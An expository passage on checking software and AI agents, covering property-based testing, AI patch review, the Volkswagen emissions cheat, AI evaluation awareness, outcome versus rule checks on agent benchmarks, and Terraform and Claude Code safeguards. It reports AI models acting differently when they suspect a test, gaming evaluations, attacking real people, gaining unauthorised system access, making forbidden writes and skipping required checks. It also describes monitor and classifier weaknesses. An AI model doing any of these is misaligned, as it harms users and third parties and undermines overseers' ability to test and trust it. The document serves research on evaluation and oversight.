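Property-based testing tries to reach such inputs without anyone having to think of them. The programmer states a property, a rule that every result must satisfy, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Claessen and Hughes (2000) popularized the method with *QuickCheck*, a tool for the programming language Haskell, and most major languages now have something similar.

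If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the shares that `split` returns, a suitable pair of rules is

$$s_1 + \dots + s_n = \text{total} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i s_i - \min_i s_i \le 1$$

Suppose the tool picks random amounts up to $100 and divides them among two to ten people. The current function breaks the first rule whenever the amount doesn't divide evenly. That happens for nearly four out of five of these inputs, so the tool will almost certainly find the bug within a few tries. It then looks for a simpler input that still fails, a step called shrinking, and may end up with one cent divided between two people, where each person gets nothing. This is easier to understand than a failure with $87.31 and seven people.

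The rules replace an expected value for every input, but they need as much care as any specification. A function that gives the whole refund to one person would satisfy the first rule. The second rule excludes such a function, and together the two rules determine how much each person gets, apart from who receives the extra cents. A rule that imaginary coordinates always cause an error, whatever the evaluation setting, would have been enough to catch the faulty patch to the point function, provided the tool generated such coordinates.

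Random inputs can still miss a rare fault. If a share $q$ of the generated inputs triggers it, the probability that $N$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^N$$

When a customer transferred money from an account to itself, the bank's payment tool from the discussion of proofs broke the rule that the total must stay the same. If the test generator picks both accounts at random from 1,000, it picks the same account twice in only 0.1% of tests, so 100 tests will miss the bug about 90% of the time. With a toy bank of five accounts, it does so in a fifth of tests, and 100 tests will almost certainly find the bug. Programmers can also have the generator try special cases more often, but they need some idea of where bugs might be.

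If $N$ random tests all pass, a reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/N$ of the inputs fail. For 10,000 tests, that is 0.03%. A bank with a million transfers a day could still have up to 300 failures a day, and even this limit holds only if the customers' transfers resemble the generated ones. If the generator never produces amounts above $1,000, no number of tests will show what happens when a balance becomes too large for the computer's number format. A proof would cover these cases if its model of the program includes them, but a property-based test is usually much quicker to write and runs the real code.

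### What readers overlook

Tests have limits, but reading the code is not a safe replacement for them. In another case from the study by Wang, Pradel and Liu, a patch for the web framework Django changed how the program encodes data about a user's visit. The patch passed the benchmark's tests, but an existing test elsewhere in the project failed because the old decoding function could not read the new format. The patch didn't touch the decoder, so a reviewer reading the changed lines would have had to remember that it existed and compare it with the new encoder. The test caught the error without anyone having to remember the decoder. A programmer had written the test years before or for some other purpose, and rerunning it after every change takes almost no effort.

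AI reviewers overlook such errors too. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had all passed the benchmark's tests. After the recheck of the labels, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, but it still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Two of the researchers work for a company whose software has an AI model review every change.

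If one Django patch in six is wrong before review, an estimate based on the stricter tests, such a reviewer raises the share of correct patches from 83% before review to 91% among those accepted. That is a worthwhile gain for about 12 cents per review, but an added test that exposes a particular error will catch it every time it returns. These figures may also understate the models' accuracy. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, a language model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour the stricter test checked for, so accepting some of them may have been right.

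For a bug fix, a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is especially informative. It shows that the bug was real, at least for that input, and that the patch changed the result. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners strongly prefer AI fixes that come with such a test. Human programmers often leave it out too. Only 39% of their 2024 fixes for one common type of crash included any change to the tests.

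A test that also passes on the old code gives no evidence that the patch fixed anything, though it may still protect existing behaviour. *Merged, Not Measured* found that the tests also passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 merged performance fixes with tests. Tests that check only a program's answers can do this because a slow program can still give the right answers. A test has to measure speed to support the claim that a program has become faster. A reviewer can find out whether a test passes only with the patch by running it once without the patch.

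## What if behaviour changes during a test?

A maintainer who merges a patch because its tests passed assumes that the code will behave the same way in use. Anyone who relies on a trial run of a command makes the same assumption. An outdated blockchain preview is wrong because the state has changed, but this assumption can fail even if the state stays the same, because the code or the agent may respond to the test itself. How likely that is depends on whether the simulator runs a fixed instruction, a program or an agent.

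A database command that sets the price of item 12 to $40 contains no conditions, so it can't behave differently in a test than in real use. If it runs cleanly in an accurate copy, it should do the same in the real database. The main risk is that some databases automatically run other code whenever a price changes, and that code may contain conditions.

A program can contain conditions, often for good reasons. A shop's software may charge real cards when customers use it and call a pretend payment service everywhere else. If $b(a,e)$ stands for the effects of action $a$ in environment $e$, a trial measures $b(a,\text{test})$. To predict the real run from it, one also needs

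$$b(a,\text{test}) = b(a,\text{real})$$

Somebody has to establish separately that a program behaves the same way in a test as in real use, perhaps by reading its code or proving something about it. Repeating the test doesn't help, because even a thousand clean runs in the test environment don't show how the program behaves outside it.

CAPER partly avoids the problem, because it keeps the files from the trial and doesn't run an approved command a second time.

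An agent may also recognise a test even if no programmer wrote code to detect one. This ability is called test awareness, and it can affect which action the agent proposes. A clean result then supports predictions only about situations the agent interprets in the same way. Trying out one shell command doesn't normally involve running an agent, so the problem arises mostly when developers test a whole agent before release or when a command starts another agent.

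### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

The best-known case of a program that behaved differently in tests concerns diesel cars. In the US certification test, a car drives a fixed cycle on laboratory rollers. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on real roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and hills. Two of the cars also went through the certification cycle at a state laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

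| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not measured | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly roads |

On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it did in the laboratory. The laboratory figures varied little between runs, so repeating the certification test would only have made people more confident in a misleading result.

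Some innocent explanations didn't fit. The cars showed no fault codes. Engines usually emit more after a cold start, but only the laboratory cycle included one. Driving conditions mattered somewhat. On a highway trip of nearly 4,000 km, car B averaged six times the limit but met it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A road test confined to those stretches would have missed the problem.

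The measurements showed a gap but not its cause, and smaller gaps are common. Light-duty diesel vehicles that had passed in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the limits in real use, according to a study of 11 major markets (ICCT, 2017).

Cars A and B were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the road study raised the questions that led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator to the cause. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted installing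 the software in nearly half a million vehicles, according to Yacobucci (2015), a researcher for the US Congress.

### How often do AI models suspect a test?

When researchers ask, AI models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 language models to classify them. Each transcript received a score $x$ for how strongly the model's answers pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated a measure called AUROC:

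$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(x_{\text{test}} > x_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(x_{\text{test}} = x_{\text{real}})$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect classification gives 1. The models' AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than older models from the same company.

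The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without a prompt, which assumes the models answered honestly. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may differ from what a company's customers send.

Some models raise the possibility of a test on their own. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its pre-release tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

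According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in audit transcripts and found that test awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. This measure is stricter than the institute's. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much.

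*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the US level within a few months.

### Does suspicion change what a model does?

A model may consider that it could be in a test and still act exactly as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't show whether behaviour changed. To find out, researchers have to compare runs of the same task that differ only in what the model believes about the test.

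peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a small comparison of this kind, using a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. When the instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If the 34% resembled real use, a tester who saw only the 7% would underestimate the problem almost fivefold. But this was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

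Models can also behave worse in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but describing what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the rate in opposite directions. The models may therefore have done worse in the tests partly because they guessed the purpose wrongly.

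*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) directly altered the internal activity of several models to make them more or less aware of being tested. This significantly affected their safety, but the effect varied between models, so correcting every test result by a standard amount would be a mistake.

Suspicion weakens a prediction even when nobody has found a change in behaviour. Suppose an agent completes $N = 1{,}000$ test runs without doing any harm. If the test itself makes no difference, the 95% limit of about $3/N$ from random testing applies here too, which is 0.3% of similar real runs. Now suppose that the agent considered the possibility of a test in a share $w$ of the runs, and that a very cautious developer counts only the rest. The limit becomes

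$$\frac{3}{(1-w)N}$$

With $w = 0.96$, only 40 runs are left and the limit rises to 7.5%. This limit is probably far too pessimistic, because the agent may have behaved normally in most of the other 960. But without a comparison, the developer doesn't know how many of them to count. Even the 40 may be unreliable, since a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

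Harmful behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspected that nothing was real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them.

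### Testing under real conditions

Road tests were practical for cars because a few days of driving add little pollution. They can also be fairly cheap. CAFEE (2019), slides from the university centre that did the study, puts the award at about $69,387, though it also credits "serendipity" with a major role. ICCT (2014) compiled a larger set of measurements, covering 15 cars and 97 trips that totalled more than 140 hours, when European officials were already planning to add real driving to the approval of new models. After the Volkswagen finding, the EPA added checks for such software to its own tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

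An agent tested on real systems can cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. The test may also need to be long. If an agent does harm in one of every 1,000 real runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of observing harm at least once. Starting with a few users or small payments limits the damage, but the agent may behave differently when more is at stake.

OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use without letting a new model affect anyone. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the method, which takes the beginnings of real conversations, without identifying details, and has the new model continue them. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't do the same, because users' conversations are private. The conversations also come from people using an older model, who may ask a more capable one for different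 things.

Developers can also compare an agent's behaviour across environments. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between safety tests and real use. A large gap is worth investigating, although it may have an ordinary cause, like the hilly roads in the emissions study. Matching results from two test environments are weaker evidence than they appear, because an agent may suspect a test in both. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even measures of test awareness need data from real use to confirm that they work. Developers can't obtain all of that evidence before release.

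Monitoring after release provides such data, but only once harm is possible. The Volkswagen notice concerned cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so some had been polluting for years. ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered software of this kind as one reason to collect more on-road measurements. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), AI monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review, but the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

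Searching old records can take a lot of work too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only after finding more transcripts in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further incidents as serious.

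Monitoring can improve later tests by revealing failures. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and turned the observed failures into new tests. Improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and audits that look for bad behaviour.

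A rule that checks the real action doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in tests. For example, a $500 limit on refunds applies to the call that the agent actually makes. But a rule that allows a script to run will still miss any of the script's effects that the rule doesn't describe, including those that never occurred in a test.

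## Do outcome checks and rule checks fail on the same cases?

If outcome checks and rule checks missed the same mistakes, a developer could use whichever takes fewer resources. Testing this requires applying both to the same runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applies them to 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 airline and shop tasks three times without a guard and three times with each of three guards. Both models are old, so their error rates matter less than the differences between the checks.

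The checks scored finished conversations, so they couldn't stop any actions. But if a check can't detect a mistake afterwards, a guard that uses the same evidence will probably miss it too.

### A forbidden cancellation that ends politely

In one conversation, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow this cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation and the conversation ends smoothly. Im scored every conversation in four ways:

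- Final-state scoring compares the database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's reference solution. It failed this run because the reservation should still have existed.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls and answers "pass" or "fail". It passed the run.
- A second version of the judge also receives the company's policy.
- A write check compares two facts: whether the reference solution includes a write (a call that changes the database) and whether the agent made one. It failed this run because the agent made a write where the solution has none.

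Final-state scoring is an outcome check with an ideal criterion, because the reference solution specifies what the database should contain. A simulation guard at a real airline would have no reference solution. It would predict that the action cancels the reservation, as the customer asked, and might well approve it.

Im had the AI judge assess each conversation twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that final-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that final-state scoring passed.

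By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of all conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with final-state scoring on 53.4% of them, almost as often as this judge did. The consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because two judges that each passed 96% of conversations at random would agree about 92% of the time.

The polite ending may be part of the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied failed runs from the same benchmark and found that AI judges were more likely to recognise a failure when the agent admitted it than when the agent wrongly reported success. Giving one judge the full task specification didn't help. Its AUROC went from 0.640 to 0.632, where 0.5 is guessing.

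### Which verdicts were right?

Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts or the reference solutions. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it unchanged. They then resolved their disagreements together. Eleven of the conversations contained a forbidden write.

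In the main test, both versions of the judge passed all 11. Im had shortened long conversations for that test, so the table gives results with the complete conversations and includes two stronger models as judges.

| Check | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
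| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The policy made little difference to the weaker judges. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write once it had the policy, but it also wrongly failed 40 of the 55 conversations where the agent did everything right, so as a guard it would have stopped most of the legitimate work.

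The write check caught all 11 forbidden writes without using a language model, but this result follows partly from how Im defined them. Im counted a write as forbidden only if the human label was negative and the reference solution contained no write, and the write check tests for that second condition. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the write check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29 cases, the agent was supposed to change the data and did, but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

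The write check also needs the benchmark's answers, which a deployed service lacks. Im suggests that a company could specify whether to expect a write for each type of request. That might work for a question about opening hours. But whether to expect a write for a cancellation depends on the fare, the booking time and the insurance, so the company would have to spell out the eligibility rule.

None of the four methods agreed with the human labels on policy compliance more often than a rule that always answers "compliant". The question was also hard for the two annotators, who agreed on 65% of the conversations at first and on 74% after deciding to judge compliance by the final state. Under that criterion, an agent that skipped a required check but left the correct data would probably count as compliant. The labels therefore can't show how often agents reach a correct result while breaking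 the rules.

### Correct data after a skipped check

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Near-Miss*. They ran six models on the airline's 50 tasks, four times each. In 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed any data, depending on the model, the final data were correct but the agent had not looked up something it needed to apply the policy. The figure is a share of runs, though Im cites it as a share of state-changing calls.

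In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Some agents believe the customer and cancel without opening the reservation. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up the same as it would have after a proper check.

As with the refund paid without an eligibility check, an outcome check can't detect the omission. A lookup changes nothing, so in the earlier notation $T(s,\text{lookup}) = s$, and therefore

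$$T\big(T(s,\text{lookup}),\text{cancel}\big) = T(s,\text{cancel})$$

The omission shows up in the data only when a customer gives a false date.

Rabinovich and colleagues looked for skipped lookups using software that turns the policy into code. The code looks up the information it needs to check whether a proposed change follows the policy. For each change an agent had made, the researchers ran the code and searched the earlier conversation for the lookups the code made, or for others that would have given the same information. For example, an agent that had listed all of a customer's reservations didn't need to look one up separately.

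Recognising such equivalents is difficult. On about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled, search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex found every skipped check, but more than half of its alarms were false, and using it would have given a rate of 17% to 20% instead of 7%. The researchers used Claude's code for their main results, but they had selected it on the same labelled runs. The agents most often skipped checking a flight's status. The researchers had added the tool for this check, so the rate might be different with the original tools.

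### What counts as a broken procedure?

Other studies give much higher figures because they count more kinds of violation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs from the older τ-bench. They counted false statements, such as an invented price or a misquoted rule, as well as forbidden actions. They inspected all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. A guard that only checks or simulates tool calls would miss the false statements.

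*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the procedure separately for 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In its opening example, two agents file the same dispute about an unauthorised payment. Because the bank wants written confirmation, a US regulation requires it to tell the customer and provide an address. Only one agent does this, but both disputes look identical in the database.

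Seven models produced 840 runs. The result was correct in 582, but the agent also followed the procedure in only 116. For GPT-5.4, the published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct how the two checks overlapped:

| GPT-5.4 | Followed the procedure | Broke the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 25 | 52 |
| Wrong result | 1 | 42 |

The procedure check failed 42 of the 43 runs that the outcome check failed, and 52 others. It failed any run that missed even one requirement, however minor, so it failed 78% of all runs and would have overlapped heavily with almost any other check. The overlap doesn't make the outcome check redundant, because a guard as strict as the procedure check would be unusable.

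Fixed program rules rejected only 137 of the 466 runs with a correct result but a broken procedure. Only an AI judge caught the other 329, because telling whether the agent explained a customer's rights or made a misleading promise requires reading the conversation. In a check of 120 runs, an expert agreed with 95% of the judge's fail verdicts but only 70% of its pass verdicts. The researchers had used the same runs to develop the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

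### Why did one set of gates help and another not?

Im's three guards, or gates, did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. Without a gate, 60 of 540 conversations contained a forbidden write, 58 of them at the airline. With the strictest gate, the number was 54. By contrast, the rule checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* clearly raised the success rate at the same airline. The two kinds of gate received very different information.

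Reddy and colleagues' gates apply fixed rules to the current database, regardless of what the customer has said. Im's gates used GPT-4.1 mini to verify each proposed write. The model received the full policy and a shortened version of the conversation, but not the database. The shortened version contained the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, or only the last eight if the total still exceeded 6,000 characters.

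In one shop conversation, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. The verifier's digest cut tool results off at 800 characters, and the order's status was at character 950. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because nothing in the digest confirmed that the order was pending, and the gate ended the conversation. In another, the digest was missing the messages in which the customer proved their identity, so the verifier rejected a valid cancellation and return, and the agent gave up. Tool results were often cut at the shop, where 59.4% were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% at the airline.

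Im suggests that the lost evidence may have caused the gates to fail. This explains the false blocks in these two conversations well, but not the forbidden writes that got through at the airline, because a verifier that rejects whatever it can't confirm should become stricter when evidence is missing. The model's judgment is a more likely cause of those writes. When GPT-4.1 mini acted as a judge with the policy and the complete conversation, it still passed all 11 of them. The gates also rarely blocked anything. The first only recorded the verifier's objection, and the second let the agent revise its action twice and then allowed it anyway. Only the third could stop a write, and it ended just 15 conversations.

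Im counted forbidden writes, while Reddy and colleagues measured completed tasks with a different agent, so the results aren't perfectly comparable. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of gate on the same runs.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) adds some support for fixed rules. Its gate, derived from the same airline policy, raised the success rate of a large Qwen model from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy.

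Another experiment tested whether giving an agent the right information is enough. The agent had to carry out the steps of a project when asked, in a permitted order and normally only once. The same large model succeeded in 38% of the runs when it had only the conversation and in 55% when it also received an accurate checklist. A direct instruction each turn, such as "already done", raised this to 84%, and a gate that refused invalid steps raised it to 98%. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then did the step again.

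Enforcing the gate's judgment can also worsen performance. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise a cue in ordinary text, a smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone. Gates seem to work best when a program can check the rule against a reliable record.

An organisation's records may contain facts that neither the user nor the agent knows. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in it, called "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that only managers and human resources may read, but nothing in its name or location shows this. Each of five models broke the policy in at least 54 of 60 such cases. A check of the visible content classified 68.8% of all cases correctly, compared with 93.0% for a check that also used the organisation's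 records. Wu and Gong built the records and the cases, so the records contained everything the check needed, but real companies' records are rarely so complete.

### Which check catches which failure?

The table puts these results together with those from earlier tests. A dagger (†) marks a cell that rests on argument alone.

| Failure | Outcome check | Rule check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden side effect | Can catch it by running the action. CAPER blocked 84% of harmful commands and 1% of their harmless twins. | Misses it if the rule reads only the command, which is the same in both twins.† |
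| Missing approval | Misses it if the data don't record approvals. At the τ²-bench shop, a guard that required the customer's "yes" hardly changed the share of correct results. | Can catch it from a log of earlier events. The same guard cut violations from 30.8% to 6.9% of writes. |
| Forbidden route to a correct result | Misses it. The final data were correct in every case that Rabinovich and colleagues counted. | Can catch it from the trace, if the rule recognises equivalent lookups. Good search code found every case in their labelled runs. |
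| Delayed harm | Catches some of it. When tasks left something persistent behind, 7.4% ended in harm with CAPER and 20.4% without. | Can limit harm that someone foresaw. A session limit kept losses below $4,800 in Ghosh's wallet scenarios. |
| Outdated state | Misses changes after the trial. A preview alone missed all 50 such cases in Ghosh's test. | Can catch it if the rule applies at the moment of commit. Conditions on the real transaction prevented a loss in all 50. |
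| Wrong specification | Could stop harm that the rules permit, if its own criterion is right.† | Enforces the mistake. One of the airline rules that Reddy and colleagues tested was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks. |

Rules about earlier events matter in practice. Sankar and colleagues replayed unguarded τ²-bench runs and found 33 writes that their policy would have denied. Of these, 17 broke a rule about earlier events and 14 broke a rule about the current data. A guard that read only the database would have missed about half of the 33.

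Both checks can miss delayed harm if they judge one step at a time, as with the series of small losing trades in Ghosh's test. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy.

### When the standard itself is wrong

A wrong specification is the hardest failure for a guard to detect because the guard checks actions against that specification. *PolicyGuard* (2026) used a language model to turn an airline's policy into a checklist, then compared the checklist with the original by hand. The checklist gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. A guard using this checklist could let an agent charge them for the fourth bag and would record no violation.

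*Agenra* (2026) gives a rough idea of how small mistakes in a policy change what it allows. The researchers altered a policy in 67 ways and confirmed each harmful difference by running an example on the real tools. Five altered policies permitted too much, 22 blocked necessary work and two did both. Another 31 showed no difference, and seven were invalid. These alterations caused false blocks far more often than missed harm, but they were systematic, and the mistakes people make may have different effects.

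Outcome checks also depend on a standard. An audit in *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) found that the labels for judging τ-bench runs didn't match the policy. One rule required the user to have named the airport, so a booking from JFK counted as a violation if the user had said only "New York". Cao and colleagues found benchmark tasks whose reference solutions leave out legitimate alternatives. Final-state scoring also failed nine of the 55 conversations that Im and the second annotator considered fully correct, even though it had each reference solution.

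## How do systems in use combine the two checks?

Outcome checks and rule checks miss different mistakes often enough that it makes sense to run both. Companies have long done this for cloud infrastructure, the rented servers, networks and databases behind their software. Many of them manage it with HashiCorp's program Terraform. An engineer or an agent writes files that describe what should exist, and Terraform works out how to make the real infrastructure match. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first computes a plan by reading the current state of the remote objects, comparing it with the files and listing the changes it proposes, without making them.

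A policy engine can then check this list against written rules before Terraform applies it. The rules apply to the planned changes rather than to the command `terraform apply`, which looks the same whether it will add a server or delete one. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* covers three engines: Sentinel, Open Policy Agent and the company's newer Terraform policy. With Sentinel, breaking a rule can trigger a warning, a stop that an authorised person may override, or a stop that nobody may override. In the last case, HashiCorp explains, somebody has to change the files or the rule before the run can continue.

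### A plan that deletes a production database

Suppose somebody asks an agent to give a shop's web server more memory. The agent also tidies the files and removes a few lines that look like leftovers but describe the database of customer orders. In simplified form, the plan is:

```
change   web-1    server     production   memory 8 GB -> 16 GB
delete   orders   database   production
```

The second line reveals a side effect that nobody asked for. If $\Delta$ is the list of planned changes, the company's rule might be

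$$\forall c \in \Delta:\;\; \mathrm{deletes\ database}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{label}(c) \ne \text{production}$$

The deletion breaks this rule, so the policy engine stops the run. The server doesn't get its extra memory either until someone restores the missing lines, because the engine checks the plan as a whole.

Now suppose the database has the label "test". On Monday, the plan correctly lists the deletion of a test database, and the rule correctly allows it. On Tuesday, in an emergency, a colleague uses the cloud provider's website to switch the live shop to that database. On Wednesday, somebody applies Monday's saved plan and deletes the customers' orders.

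A post on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains how Terraform guards against outdated plans. Terraform keeps its own record of the infrastructure and gives each new version of the record a higher number. A saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the latest number is different. But the colleague made the switch outside Terraform, so the number stayed the same.

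A new plan on Wednesday would help only if the switch had changed something that Terraform reads. If the colleague had also changed the label to "production", the plan would include the new label and the rule would block the deletion, but if the label was still "test", the second plan would pass like the first.

The Terraform policy engine can also check the result after the changes, but by then it can only report a violation. Post-conditions on a blockchain transaction give stronger protection because the network cancels the transaction if the actual result violates them.

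A plan can also be wrong from the start. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes a case in which Terraform proposed to create some objects that already existed because it lacked permission to read them. A rule that checked this plan would have judged changes based on wrong information about which objects existed. Other errors are less serious. In HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, a plan listed two changes and Terraform made only one.

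### What Claude Code's reviewer sees

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, too many for a person to study a plan for each. Its makers therefore combine permission rules and a reviewer with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that their designs converge on isolation, among other things. The agent's changes to permitted files take effect immediately, so this kind of sandbox isn't a trial run.

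In Claude Code's auto mode, which Wu and colleagues compared with CAPER, a language model called the classifier replaces the person who approves each command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first applies permission rules set by the user or the company, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. It then automatically approves most edits in the project folder and actions that only read data. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network access.

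The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that a file or webpage might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123", it may have found that ID in a search or made it up.

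Anthropic has since added some facts about the current state to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project contains any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier's default rules also forbid applying a Terraform plan that destroys resources, but the classifier doesn't normally receive the text of the plan, because it is the output of an earlier command. In the shop example, the classifier would probably have to infer the deletion from the agent's edits to the files.

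Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The test includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

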